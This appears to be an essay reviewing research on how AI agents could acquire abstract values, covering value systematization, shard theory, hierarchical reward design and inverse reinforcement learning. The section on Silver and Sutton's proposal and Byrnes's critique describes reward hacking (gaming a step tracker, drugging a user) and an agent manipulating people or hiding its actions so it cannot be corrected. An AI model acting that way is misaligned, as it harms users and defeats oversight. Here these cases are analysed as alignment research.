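Cortese, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021), in *Value signals guide abstraction during learning*, tested whether reward affects how people group things. They scanned the brains of 33 people who were learning which of two fruits each character preferred. The characters, which looked like Pac-Man, were red or green, had horizontal or vertical stripes, and faced left or right. In each block of trials, a hidden rule linked the preferred fruit to two of these features. Participants knew that one feature was irrelevant, but not which one. A block ended after a run of 8 to 12 correct choices, or after 80 trials.

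The experimenters compared two models of how people learned. Both use the temporal-difference rule without the term for the next state. The "Feature" learner treats each of the eight characters as a separate state, while the "Abstract" learner has only four states, one for each combination of the two relevant features. If a green, vertically striped character facing left turns out to like the first fruit, the Feature learner updates its estimate for that character only. The Abstract learner's update also applies to the same character facing right.

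The Abstract model fitted people's choices better in 212 of the 449 blocks, or 47 per cent. Most people's choices fitted the Feature model better in their first block and the Abstract model better in their last. However, the Abstract model had an unfair advantage, because the experimenters specified in advance which two features mattered. They also built a model that learned this by running several learners in parallel and giving more weight to those with the smallest recent errors. It described people's choices less well than the simpler models, so the study doesn't establish how people worked out what to ignore.

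In the second experiment, 22 of the participants returned to the scanner for two sessions in which they earned money by making a disc grow. They didn't know that the disc grew when activity in their visual cortex resembled the pattern for one feature of the characters. Afterwards they played 16 more blocks of the fruit game. The Abstract model fitted 123 of 176 blocks (70 per cent) when the rewarded feature was relevant to the rule, and 90 of 176 (51 per cent) when it was irrelevant.

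This is evidence that reward can influence which distinctions people use, as well as how much they like the things they already distinguish. Byrnes and Udell expect people to form concepts mainly by predicting their experience, and to attach likings to them afterwards. The two views are compatible, since the participants already knew about colours and stripes. Cortese and colleagues describe their task as one of the lowest levels of abstraction, and they can't tell whether the reward helped people build new groupings or select existing ones. They think the brain probably uses a similar method for more complex concepts, but they didn't test any. The girl in the example has to learn that it doesn't matter whether she broke a cup or lost a book, but she also has to recognise something she can't see, which is what the two admissions have in common.

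### The question before the choice

In *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities*, Aronowitz proposes that how a person divides up a problem may be part of what that person values. Her example is Masha, who grew up observing Jewish religious law and later became an atheist. Masha no longer believes or feels that mixing meat and dairy is wrong. But she still counts days from sunset, and when she plans lunch she asks herself whether to have meat or dairy. If she had asked whether she wanted something spicy, she might have eaten something else.

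In reinforcement learning, Q(s, a) has values only for the states and actions that the agent distinguishes. Everyday life isn't already divided into states, so the agent has to divide it, and a bad division can keep the agent from acting on a value it sincerely holds. Aronowitz imagines Hamza, who cares about birds and is buying windows. Suppose that clear windows kill 10 birds a year with a single pane and 9 with a double pane, while visibly coated windows kill 2 and 1. If the shop stocks all four kinds equally, single panes average 6 deaths and double panes average 5. Hamza sorts the windows by panes, so he orders double panes and can expect 5 deaths. If he had sorted them by coating, he would have ordered coated windows and could have expected 1.5. He knows that coating matters but doesn't think of it when he plans. If he regularly plans like this, Aronowitz would call him ambivalent about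 birds.

It is natural to object that these divisions are only tools that serve a person's values. This would be true of a robot built to find its way through hedge mazes. Its designer could fix the reward, then choose the way of dividing up the maze, c, that maximises

U(π_c) − C(c)

where U(π_c) is the expected utility of the best plan the robot can make with that division, and C(c) is the cost of the computation. Aronowitz replies that people's divisions also have sources other than their current rewards, such as language. In a 2018 experiment, native speakers of French and German watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. The French speakers were more likely to press it when the direction of movement changed, which is also where French tends to introduce a new verb.

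That result supports her claim about where divisions come from. She found no studies of whether people like Masha retain abandoned values this way, and infers that they do from evidence that memories update slowly. Even if they do, "value" may be too strong a word. Masha wouldn't give up anything to keep meat and dairy apart, so her question over lunch looks more like a habit. The argument about Hamza doesn't depend on this. An agent that never sorts its options into honest and dishonest ones can't reliably choose the honest one, however much reward it has received for honesty.

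### A broader value that absorbs narrower ones

In *Value systematization* (2023), Richard Ngo proposes that an agent can learn to represent its existing values as special cases of a simpler and broader one. He compares this to physics, where Newton's mechanics became a special case of general relativity. The agent has to balance the simplicity of the new value against preserving what it already values, which Ngo calls conservatism, much as scientists balance a theory's simplicity against its fit to the data.

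Suppose an agent likes Alice and Bob, both of whom have helped it. It could represent these likings as "I like people" or as "I like those who help me". Both values fit Alice and Bob, but only the first gives the agent a reason to help Chen, a stranger who has never helped it. Further rewards for being kind to Alice and Bob won't settle which value the agent should learn, because they fit both.

A preference for simplicity might lead an agent from particular likings to a general value. Suppose that in terms of the agent's concepts, "people" takes 10 bits to describe and "those who help me" takes 14. On simplicity alone, the agent would adopt the broader value. But doing so would change its attitude to Dana, a neighbour who has never helped it and to whom it is indifferent. If the agent counts each such change as c extra bits, the broader value scores 10 + c against 14, and the agent adopts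 it only if c is less than 4. Ngo gives no such formula and the numbers are invented, but they illustrate how two agents with the same history of rewards could treat a stranger differently because one is more conservative, with a larger c.

The agent's existing concepts matter too. Ngo points out that it would be strange to value doing what God wants without believing in any god. An agent that has always sorted people into helpers and others might find "those who help me" the simpler description of what it likes.

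A broader value isn't necessarily a safer one. In one of Ngo's examples, a person who values honesty for its own sake becomes a utilitarian, decides that honesty matters only when it improves people's welfare, and starts lying whenever that is useful. He worries that an AI that values emotional connections with people, or appearing trustworthy, might come to value influence over people. He also describes how a value could become narrower. An agent that values resources in general might come to value only money if money is the only resource available in its later training.

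One commenter on the essay objected that an agent that cares about Alice and Bob has no reason to start caring about people in general. It might merely use "people" as shorthand when it plans on a larger scale. If u is the value of a detailed state x, the agent can calculate the value of a summary y as

u′(y) = E[u(x) | y]

which is the average value of the detailed states that the summary might describe. Suppose the agent wants Alice and Bob to have jobs, values each job at 1, and knows only the employment rate. A rate of 90 per cent is worth 1.8 and a rate of 95 per cent is worth 1.9, so the agent works to raise employment for everyone. It then finds a plan that guarantees jobs for Alice and Bob but lowers the rate to 80 per cent. This plan is worth 2, and the agent takes it. Until then, its behaviour could have passed for concern for people in general.

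The commenter thinks people acquire general values because they forget which of their values were shorthand. Ngo agrees that this is probably part of the explanation, but gives more weight to the vagueness of narrow values. A rule against lying may not specify what counts as a lie, or what to do when the truth would break a promise. A broader value can help decide such cases, and he expects capable minds to correct thinking that doesn't make sense. Another commenter noted that people could instead add exceptions to their rules, as chess players refine their principles with experience.

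There is no direct evidence that AI systems systematize their values, and Ngo agrees that the idea is very speculative. The closest phenomenon he cites is "grokking", in which a neural network that seems to have stopped improving on its training data suddenly becomes much better at new examples. Grokking concerns how networks learn to solve problems, and the same tendency toward simple solutions may not extend to their values. Even people systematize some values more than others, and Ngo observes that they rarely feel any need to systematize their taste in food.

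### Likings that strike a bargain

In shard theory, general rules can form without replacing the particular likings. *Shard Theory* suggests that some shards become sophisticated enough that we can model them as negotiating with each other, and that this might explain why moral reflection changes people's values. The negotiation is a metaphor. Several likings affect the same decision, and plans that satisfy more of them are more likely to be chosen.

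Imagine a woman who is fond of both Alice and Bob. Whenever one of them calls, she cancels her plans with the other. Suppose each cancellation benefits the friend who called by 1 and harms the other by 3. After one call from each, both friends are 2 worse off than if she had kept her plans. Her fondness for each friend therefore gives her a reason to adopt a rule of keeping promises, although neither fondness is a liking for promise-keeping.

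This bargain gives her no reason to keep a promise to Chen, because a rule that covers only friends would serve Alice and Bob just as well. Under systematization, Chen might benefit because the broader rule is simpler, but a bargain covers only the people she already likes. It also lasts only as long as she likes them, so if she fell out with Bob, she might stop keeping her promises to him. Ngo is broadly sympathetic to shard theory but warns that bargaining could leave some of the original values with almost no influence.

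*contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer* considers such a bargain in an agent trained to seek diamonds. It argues that training would give the agent likings for various things that merely accompanied diamonds, and that a compromise between those likings would lead it to fill the universe with something other than diamonds. A defender replies that an agent with a strong liking for diamonds would reject that plan. This reply is reasonable if the agent has such a liking, but the objector doubts that it would.

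Brain imaging offers some support for the idea that likings from different contexts compete. In *Task state representations in vmPFC mediate relevant and irrelevant value signals*, 35 people alternated between a task in which colour predicted reward and one in which motion did. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region involved in valuation, reflected both an item's current value and the value it would have had in the other task. The two signals competed, and this was related to signs of competition in people's behaviour. The experiment didn't test whether competing likings ever lead to a common rule. Shard theory also doesn't explain in any detail how something as simple as a baby's tendency to reach for a lollipop could develop into something that can negotiate.

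*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that an organism's values can't be reduced to a single utility function, because they depend on many mechanisms that evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. Dependence on context doesn't by itself rule out such a function, since the context could be one of its inputs. It would be a more serious obstacle if the organism ranked the same options inconsistently in the same context. Even then, a person could value honesty in general without having combined everything else they value into one number.

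### When the concepts change

An agent that keeps learning may replace the concepts its values depend on. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (De Blanc, 2011) calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the agent's model of what its environment contains. In De Blanc's example, an agent has learned classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If it switches to quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects, it may no longer be able to tell whether it has achieved its goal.

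An agent that values only its reward signal avoids this problem, because it receives the same kind of input whatever it believes about the world. De Blanc rejects this solution because of the risk of wireheading. Still, reward has an awkward advantage over honesty or kindness as a goal, because it never has to be translated into new concepts.

His own solution is to translate the old goal. If U gives the utility of each state in the old model, and φ matches each state s in the new model to one or more states in the old one, with probabilities, then the new utility is the average of U over those matches:

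U′(s) = E[U(φ(s))]

A program searches for φ and a map in the opposite direction that together make each model as good as possible at predicting what happens in the other, including what the agent will observe.

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells and wants to stand at the right end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or somewhere between. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells. In the best of ten runs, the program matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one. It split the new middle cell almost equally between the two old inner cells, with probabilities of 0.503 and 0.496. The right end kept a utility of 1 and every other cell had 0, which is what most people would expect.

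The ends were easy to match because the agent could see them. If its goal had been the second cell from the left, the same map would have given that cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5, and it isn't obvious that the middle cell should have any utility. De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states, and the search becomes impractical when there are many.

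Matching old states to new ones may also preserve the wrong part of a value. Sotala's example is American property law, which traditionally gave landowners ownership of the air above their land to an indefinite height. After the invention of the aeroplane, Congress declared the airways public, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. Sotala suggests that the change seemed acceptable because landowners lost little that mattered to them, while everyone gained new ways to travel. An agent that carried over the old boundaries would have let landowners forbid flights overhead. To reach the court's answer, it would have to know why people wanted to own land, and past rewards for respecting fences might never have taught it that.

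## Can a designer reward different levels of behaviour separately?

An agent that has to find general values for itself may settle on the wrong ones, so a designer might prefer to write general values into the reward from the start. People often give instructions at more than one level. A relief agency might tell a driver to finish delivering the food parcels before starting on the medical kits, and to stay off flooded roads while carrying anything. The first instruction is about the order of the jobs and the second is about how to do each one, but an ordinary reward function scores only single actions in single states.

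Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides an agent's decisions into levels. A high-level policy chooses a subtask, and a low-level policy chooses the actions that carry it out. Researchers developed these methods to make long tasks easier to learn, and only recently asked what rewards a designer should write for each level.

### Long actions and little Skinners

*Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) extends the idea of an action to include options. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a probability of stopping in each state. For example, "deliver food" can start whenever a robot is carrying food, and stops when the food is at the depot. The high-level policy chooses between options as an ordinary policy chooses between actions.

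The reward for an option is whatever the agent can expect to collect while it runs. If it runs for k steps, this is

r_opt(s, o) = E[r₁ + γr₂ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ]

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1, a delivery gives a reward of 30 and there is no discounting. A delivery that takes ten steps is worth 20, and the high-level policy can compare that value with those of other options without evaluating each step. But the 20 still comes from a single reward function, not from a separate reward for the option.

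*Feudal Reinforcement Learning* (Dayan and Hinton, 1993) gave each level of an agent its own reward. The agent had to find a goal in a maze of 32 by 32 squares. One manager was responsible for the whole maze, four managers below it for a quarter each, and so on down to small blocks of squares. A manager could order the level below to go north, south, east or west, or to search for the goal within the current area, and only the lowest level moved the agent.

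Managers reward obedience, even when the order was a mistake. A sub-manager that goes east when told to earns its reward even if the goal lies to the west. If it disobeys and reaches the goal, it earns nothing. This lets the lower levels become good at moving around before the agent has found the goal. A manager doesn't tell its sub-managers the purpose of an order or see how they carry it out.

The feudal agent started more slowly than an ordinary Q-learner because it wasted moves on impossible orders. Later it learned to reach the goal much faster, and the same happened after the experimenters moved the goal. It had also learned journeys that its current goal didn't require, such as crossing from one quarter to another, which helped it explore. Dayan and Hinton warn that they made little effort to tune either learner, so the comparison is rough.

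They describe the result as a mind made up of "a hierarchy of little Skinners", after B. F. Skinner, the psychologist who studied how reward and punishment shape behaviour. A sub-manager needn't understand an order such as "go east", which only affects which moves earn it a reward. This works well in a maze, but it would be a poor way to pass on a value. If the top manager in a sales program cared about honesty but ordered the level below only to get the customer's agreement, the sub-manager would earn its reward even if it lied to get that agreement. To protect honesty, the manager would have to include it in the order and check that the sub-manager complied.

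### A rule that depends on the past

Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*, define the designer's problem as finding a pair of reward functions. An agent trains on the pair, and a separate measure of fitness then scores its behaviour. The best pair is the one that leads to the highest score. The two functions are

r_L(s, o, a) and r_H(o⁻, s, o)

The low-level reward r_L scores action a in state s while the agent is pursuing subtask o, so a designer can use it to specify how to do that subtask. The high-level reward r_H scores the choice of subtask o in state s after subtask o⁻, so a designer can use it to specify what should come next. A "flat" reward r(s, a) depends on neither the current subtask nor the previous one.

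One of their rules is to deliver all supplies of one type before switching to the other. Suppose a robot is standing empty-handed at the depot, with one food parcel and one medical kit left to collect. It should fetch whichever type it delivered last. The state is the same whichever type that was, so a flat reward for fetching food has to be the same too. The high-level reward can be high for fetching food after delivering food and low after delivering a kit.

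The obstacle disappears if the state includes a record of the last subtask. Qian and colleagues' own high-level policy works this way, treating the previous subtask and the state of the world as one enlarged state. Their proof therefore shows the limits of a reward defined on an incomplete state, and a designer who notices what is missing can add it. The previous subtask is not always enough, since a rule against delivering the same type three times in a row requires a memory of the last two deliveries. Reward machines, which track an agent's progress with a small automaton, can store longer histories, but Qian and colleagues note that researchers have used them mainly to speed up learning and have not yet studied how easily people can specify them.

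Many moral rules depend on the past in the same way. Whether someone should be at the station at noon may depend on a promise they made last week, but a reward based only on who is at the station is the same whether they came to keep that promise or to catch a train.

A flat reward can sometimes make an agent follow a rule that the reward can't express. For example, the designer could penalise the robot for picking up a medical kit while any food remains. A robot that starts with nothing delivered would then deliver all the food before any kits, and never break the rule. But it would have to start with food even when the kits were closer. If it took over from another robot that had just delivered a kit, it would go for the food and break the rule, because it wouldn't have learned the rule it followed in training.

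### Two reward functions from a language model

Qian and colleagues' method uses a language model, GPT-4o, to write both reward functions as short programs. The prompt describes the task and the available subtasks, includes parts of the simulator's code, and gives the rule in plain English. GPT-4o first writes eight versions of the low-level reward. The method discards any that don't run or that refer to information the agent doesn't have. It adds each remaining version to a reward for completing subtasks and trains a low-level policy on the sum. It then keeps the policies that can still complete their subtasks.

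The language model then writes eight versions of the high-level reward. The method adds each valid version to the reward for the whole task and uses the sum to train a high-level policy on top of one of the surviving low-level policies. It returns the combinations that complete the task. Nobody corrects the drafts along the way, and the fitness measure is used only in the final evaluation.

For the delivery robot, one of the resulting high-level rewards gives 5 points for fetching the same type of object as the last one delivered, if any are left. A low-level reward deducts 5 points for each step in a danger zone during a delivery. These rewards are meant to change which behaviour is best, unlike potential-based bonuses. They also determine how much following a rule matters compared with speed, a trade-off set by the language model. Each step deducts 1 point, so the robot scores higher by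 breaking the same-type rule when giving up one bonus saves more than five steps.

The flat rewards show the errors that missing information can cause. In one, GPT-4o created a variable for the type of object last delivered, set it to −1 and added a comment that the type would be inferred from context. No object has that number, so the robot could never earn the bonus. Another flat reward, for a robot that had to alternate between moving apples and eggs to a sink, gave 5 points for every attempt to pick something up or put it down, whether or not the attempt succeeded, as long as items of the supposedly correct type were left. A robot could earn more by repeating a useless attempt than by moving the food, which earned 10 points per item and took many steps. Randløv and Alstrøm's simulated cyclist rode in circles because of the same kind of error.

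### How well the rewards worked

The experimenters used three simulated worlds:

- In Rescue World, a robot delivers food and medical supplies. It should finish one type before starting the other and avoid danger zones while carrying anything.
- In iTHOR, a household simulator, a robot moves apples and eggs to a sink. It should alternate between them and stay away from a stool when it is dealing with eggs.
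- In Kitchen, an agent makes a salad and should chop the tomato, the onion and the lettuce in that order. Its low-level policies are fixed in advance, so only the high-level reward matters.

GPT-4o wrote 24 candidates for each world and each type of reward, in three batches of eight. The experimenters also trained agents on rewards they wrote by hand. The table shows the percentage of policies that reached expert level overall, meaning they got the highest possible score on every rule.

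| World | Hierarchical, by GPT-4o | Flat, by GPT-4o | Hierarchical, by hand | Flat, by hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rescue World | 69.2 | 12.5 | 80 | 0 |
| iTHOR | 62.5 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Kitchen | 92.9 | 10 | 100 | 100 |

For GPT-4o's rewards, the percentages cover only candidates whose agents completed the task. The 69.2 per cent in Rescue World must be 9 policies out of 13, and the 92.9 per cent in Kitchen must be 13 out of 14. As shares of all 24 candidates, these are 38 and 54 per cent. The flat rewards produced at most three such policies in Rescue World and one in Kitchen, so the hierarchical rewards remain well ahead. But a designer using this method would have to discard many candidates, and would need a way to tell which to keep.

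In Kitchen, the state shows which ingredients the agent has already chopped, so a flat reward can express the order. The handwritten flat reward worked every time. GPT-4o wrote only one correct flat candidate, because it had to work out from coordinates whether the agent was chopping an onion. In the hierarchical version, "chop onion" was already one of the options. The hierarchy wasn't needed to express the rule, but it made the rule much easier to write.

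In the other two worlds, the flat rewards were also handicapped because they couldn't take the previous subtask into account. Even so, some flat reward might have worked, although the handwritten ones scored zero. The experimenters evidently didn't use the trick of always putting food first, since none of the resulting policies in Rescue World followed the rule about order.

Qian and colleagues also recruited 40 people online and kept the answers of the 30 who passed attention checks, 15 for Rescue World and 15 for Kitchen. The participants read the rules, watched videos of agents without knowing how the agents had been trained, and rated how well each one followed the rules on a scale from 1 to 5. The hierarchical agents averaged 4.76 for finishing one type of supply first, and the flat agents averaged 2.42. For the order of chopping, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. Both kinds of agent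 got similar ratings for avoiding danger zones, as one would expect, since the state shows whether the robot is carrying something. The videos again showed only agents that had completed the task.

These ratings are good evidence that the agents did what the instructions asked in the worlds where they trained. Participants had no way to judge what the agents would do elsewhere.

### A reward that its user can adjust

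Qian and colleagues fix their rewards before the agent starts working, which suits a delivery robot whose instructions rarely change. Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, propose a reward that keeps changing in response to the user. They also define the two levels differently, with measurable signals that the agent tries to improve at the lower level and the user's satisfaction with the result at the upper level.

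Silver and Sutton object to rewards based on what experts think of an action before anyone has seen its effects, because an agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that the experts underrate. They prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure effects in the world, such as a student's exam results or a person's report that a cake tasted good. But no single measurement captures what a user wants, so they suggest a neural network that selects and combines measurements to suit the user's goal. For someone who wants to get fitter, it might combine heart rate, sleep and steps walked. The user's feedback then adjusts the network.

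The paper gives no formula, but a simple version would be a weighted sum of the signals,

r = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

The agent looks for the policy that earns the most reward under the current weights, while a second learning process looks for weights that lead to the best feedback from the user.

Suppose a fitness assistant can choose between a daily plan that produces 12,000 steps and 6 hours of sleep and one that produces 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep. If a thousand steps and an hour of sleep each count for 1 point, the plans score 18 and 16, so the assistant chooses the first. The user then complains of tiredness, which raises the weight on sleep to 2.5. The scores become 27 and 28, so the assistant switches to the second. The main attraction of the proposal is that a little feedback can redirect all of the agent's later learning.

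Silver and Sutton think this could also prevent disasters. In a well-known thought experiment, an AI with the goal of making paperclips uses up the Earth's resources to make them. Silver and Sutton argue that signs of human concern could change the reward before this happened, much as people revise a goal they have set for others when they see someone gaming it. They add that there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.

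### The snake pit

Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that powerful AI will probably come from agents that learn by experience, but thinks this plan for controlling them would fail. For example, an assistant rewarded for steps on a fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker. If the reward also included sleep, it could drug the user.

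With these possibilities available, any choice of weights can favour a bad plan. Suppose the paint shaker records 100,000 steps while the user sleeps for 8 hours, and the drug produces 20 hours of sleep and no steps. If steps have any positive weight, the paint shaker scores higher than the sensible plan of 8,000 steps and 8 hours of sleep. If only sleep counts, the drug scores higher. The user's complaints can't fix this, because no combination of positive weights makes the sensible plan the best one. Byrnes imagines a reward with a hundred adjustable weights and calls it a "100-dimensional snake pit", because a clever way of choosing between settings doesn't help if all of them are dangerous.

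The obvious fix is to include the user's distress among the signals. In a podcast that Byrnes quotes, Silver describes a system that has human well-being as its overall goal and changes course when people show distress, though he says he doesn't claim to have the answers. Byrnes replies that such an agent could get more reward by forcing or manipulating people into showing happiness. He gives the same reply to Silver and Sutton's suggestion, in a footnote, that human feedback could be seen as the agent's one overall reward.

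The disagreement is about whether people can correct the reward in time. At present, developers train an agent, see what it does wrong, change the reward and try again. Byrnes expects this to work for some time. It would stop working with an agent that could foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it was doing. Silver and Sutton's answer to the paperclip problem assumes that people will notice a problem early, while they can still change the reward. That assumption is reasonable for a fitness assistant that makes its user tired, but much less so for an agent that benefits from keeping its user unaware.

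Sutton replied to the essay in an April 2025 post on X, and Byrnes answered him there. In a talk that the essay quotes, Sutton asks whether people fear AIs that don't exist yet because of something about the AIs, or only because humans tend to distrust strangers. Byrnes objects that Silver and Sutton's own paper makes detailed predictions about future agents based on how the agents' algorithms work, and that the agents' motives can be predicted the same way.

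A reader of the essay gave a more technical reply, arguing that bad rewards limit an agent's abilities as well as its values. An agent rewarded for research papers would learn to write papers that only looked good, so developers would have to solve the problem before their agents became very capable. Byrnes thinks the owner can easily avoid this by keeping a reward button and pressing it only after the results are confirmed, for instance when the profits are in the bank. The agent would learn to make money without learning to care about its owner, and the arrangement would work until the agent could seize the button. The reader doubted that people could judge superhuman work this way without giving up most of the benefit of automation. Waiting would also do little to make the agent honest, since some lies are never discovered.

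Byrnes's argument is strongest against an agent that searches thoroughly for whatever earns the most reward. He challenges readers to write down a reward function and promises to show how an agent could exploit it. This is a good way to find flaws, but it doesn't prove that every reward function has a fatal one. An assistant that had learned to encourage walks, and was never rewarded for anything else, might not consider the paint shaker. Turner made the same point about the robot and its reward button.

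Relying on such habits also has dangers, as Byrnes acknowledges in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). If the reward keeps reshaping an agent's desires, the agent may come to want whatever exploits the reward. If the reshaping stops early, the agent's desires will depend on the order of its experiences and on how it extends its concepts to new cases, including the ontological crises that de Blanc studied. Byrnes doesn't see either option as clearly better.

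### Whose concepts?

Qian and colleagues' method can get an agent to follow quite a subtle rule, but the designer has already done much of the conceptual work. The designer supplies the subtasks and explains the rule in terms of them in the prompts. GPT-4o didn't have to work out what "finish one type first" means for a robot, because the prompt specified that the robot should pick up the same type of object it had last delivered, if any remained. Qian and colleagues list discovering options as an open problem. Potapov and Rodionov wanted the agent to build its own levels of description, which is harder and leaves the designer less able to say what each level will represent.

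Suppose the relief agency adds blankets to its supplies. The reward program covers only food and medical supplies, so the robot would get no reward for fetching a second blanket after the first. A human driver would apply the rule to blankets without being told to. GPT-4o could probably write a new reward in seconds, but the robot would need to train again. The general idea is in the language model and the designer, while the robot has learned only what to do with two types of supplies.

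Rewarding levels separately also doesn't help an agent recognise what it should value. For example, a customer service program might have options for greeting a customer, explaining a product and closing a sale. Honesty concerns how it explains the product, so a designer would put it in the low-level reward, which can apply a penalty during explanations only. But the penalty would again apply only to lies that the designer detects, whereas the map in Rescue World marked every danger zone.

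Silver and Sutton's reward network might learn a concept such as fitness from a user's reactions, without anyone having to program it. But the concept would then be in the network rather than in the agent, and the agent might exploit the network's mistakes, as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's looping agent did.

An agent might still acquire a general value from rewards at two levels. If a robot earned the bonus with dozens of types of supplies, the simplest thing for it to learn might be to repeat the last type, whatever it was. An experimenter could then introduce blankets, give no bonus for them and see whether the robot finished the blankets before moving on, even when that meant a longer route. Qian and colleagues tested their agents only on the types of objects the reward was written for.

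## Can an agent learn abstract values by watching people?

People act on general values every day, so a designer who can't write a reward for honesty might let an agent watch honest people instead. The agent would have to infer what they care about from what they do. In inverse reinforcement learning, it does this by finding a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. Ng and Russell set out the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) with two uses in mind. A machine could learn a skill from an expert, or a scientist could find out what reward an animal or other natural system is pursuing.

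The agent could also copy what it sees, but a copied policy works only in the surroundings it came from. An agent that has memorised an ambulance driver's turns can't adapt when a road closes, while one that has inferred that the driver wants to reach the hospital can look for another road. Abstract values also have to hold in new situations, so it matters whether inferred rewards carry over to them.

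### Reading preferences from noisy choices

The simplest assumption is that people always choose what is best by their own reward function. Nobody does, so many methods use the Boltzmann model, in which better actions are more likely but never certain:

P(a | s) = exp(βQ(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s, a′))

The sum runs over all the actions a′ available in state s, and Q(s, a) is the return from taking action a and choosing as well as possible afterwards. β measures how reliably the person picks the better action. When β is 0, the person chooses at random, and when β is very large, the person almost always chooses the best action.

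Suppose tea is worth 1 to someone and coffee is worth 0. With β at 1 they choose tea 73 per cent of the time, and with β at 3 they choose it 95 per cent of the time. An observer who sees them choose tea 73 per cent of the time can work backwards and infer that the difference in value multiplied by β is 1. But the observer can't separate the two factors, because a difference of 2 with β at 0.5 produces the same choices. Most of the results below assume that the observer already knows β.

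Under this model, mistakes are useful evidence. If someone chose tea every time, an agent could learn only that they prefer it to coffee, but if they occasionally choose coffee by mistake, the agent can use the frequency of those mistakes to estimate how strongly they prefer tea.

### Many rewards for one behaviour

Even perfect knowledge of someone's behaviour is not enough to determine their reward function. For example, a reward of 0 for everything makes every policy optimal, so it fits anyone who acts optimally. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch) credits Russell with pointing out the general problem in 1998.

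Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out what an observer can't determine about a person's rewards, even with unlimited data. If the person always acts optimally, the observer can rule out only those rewards that would make a different set of actions best. If the person follows the Boltzmann model, the observer learns much more, but still can't detect potential-based shaping, whose bonuses cancel out over time. The observer also can't tell how a reward is divided among the possible results of an action, because only the average affects behaviour. For example, if pressing a button is equally likely to open a red door or a blue door, someone who gets 2 for red and 0 for blue will press it exactly as often as someone who gets the reverse.

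*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves a similar limit for a much wider class of environments, including continuous ones. As long as the environment stays the same, an observer can determine a reward only up to shaping and changes in the reward for events that never happen.

This ambiguity is often harmless, because the rewards that fit the evidence may all recommend the same actions. But it can matter when the environment changes. If the button now always opens the red door, pressing it is worth 2 or 0, depending on which reward the agent learned. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that if a new environment changes the effects of an action, then for any value, some reward that fits all the old behaviour gives the action that value. Their proof requires rewards that depend on where an action leads. Rewards that depend only on the state and the action avoid this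 problem, but shaping can still make them fail.

### When left and right change places

Suppose an agent in state S can go left to A, where it gets a reward of 1, or right to B, where it gets 0. The episode then ends, and the discount factor is 0.9. Going left is worth 0.9 and going right is worth 0. An observer who watches an expert might learn a different reward function that gives 1.8 for going left, 0 for going right, −1 at A and 0 at B. Under this reward, going left is worth 1.8 − 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going right is worth 0. Both values match the true returns, so the observer could never discover the mistake by watching the expert longer.

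Now swap the destinations, so that left leads to B and right leads to A.

| | Going left | Going right |
|---|---|---|
| Original layout, true reward | 0.9 | 0 |
| Original layout, learned reward | 0.9 | 0 |
| Swapped layout, true reward | 0 | 0.9 |
| Swapped layout, learned reward | 1.8 | −0.9 |

The true reward favours going right, but an agent with the learned reward goes left and gets nothing.

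As with the stored rewards described earlier, this happens because the shaping bonus is attached to an action instead of to the state it led to. The bonus here comes from a potential of 2 for A and 0 for everything else. Moving from S to A adds 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, and leaving A subtracts 2, which turns the true reward of 1 into −1. After the swap, an agent that goes left still gets the 1.8 but never has the 2 subtracted.

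As a remedy, Fu, Luo and Levine propose learning a reward that depends only on the current state, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. In the example, such a reward matches the expert's choices only if A is worth 1 more than B, and after the swap it then correctly favours going right. They prove that this works under any dynamics if the true reward also depends only on the state and the training environment meets a condition they call decomposability.

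A board on which every move takes the agent to a square of the other colour shows why the condition is necessary. If white squares have a potential of 1, black squares have a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9, the shaping bonus is −1 on every white square and 0.9 on every black one. This bonus depends only on the state, and it has no effect on behaviour because the agent has to alternate between colours. But if a later environment lets the agent stay where it is, it can sit on a black square and collect 0.9 on every step. If the expert had been free to stay put during training, its behaviour would have shown that it had no preference for black squares.

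Their algorithm trains a classifier to tell the expert's steps from the agent's, and builds the classifier's score from two parts:

f = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

Under these conditions, in deterministic environments, g ideally converges to the true reward, plus or minus a constant, and h to the expert's value function. The designer can then keep g and discard h. In tests where the environment changed substantially between learning and use, agents trained on g behaved optimally or nearly so, while methods that did not account for shaping failed.

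A reward that depends only on states is poorly suited to capturing honesty. Whether a sale was honest depends on how the salesperson got the customer to agree, and an honest sale and a dishonest one may end in the same state. The reward could distinguish them only if the state included a record of what the salesperson had said.

### Watching an expert in two places

An observer can also resolve the ambiguity by watching the same expert in more than one environment. Let L and R be the learned rewards for going left and right, and let a and b be the learned rewards at A and B. In the original layout, the expert's noisy choices show that left is worth 0.9 more than right:

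L + 0.9a − R − 0.9b = 0.9

In the swapped layout, they show that right is worth 0.9 more than left:

R + 0.9a − L − 0.9b = 0.9

Adding the equations gives a − b = 1, and subtracting them gives L = R. The misleading reward doesn't satisfy the second equation, so the observer can discard it.

Researchers had already found a condition on how different the two environments must be when the observer knows the expert's policy exactly. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that this condition is not enough when the observer has only a sample of the expert's behaviour, and gives one that is. It also shows when a single expert is enough, if the new environment differs only slightly from the old one.

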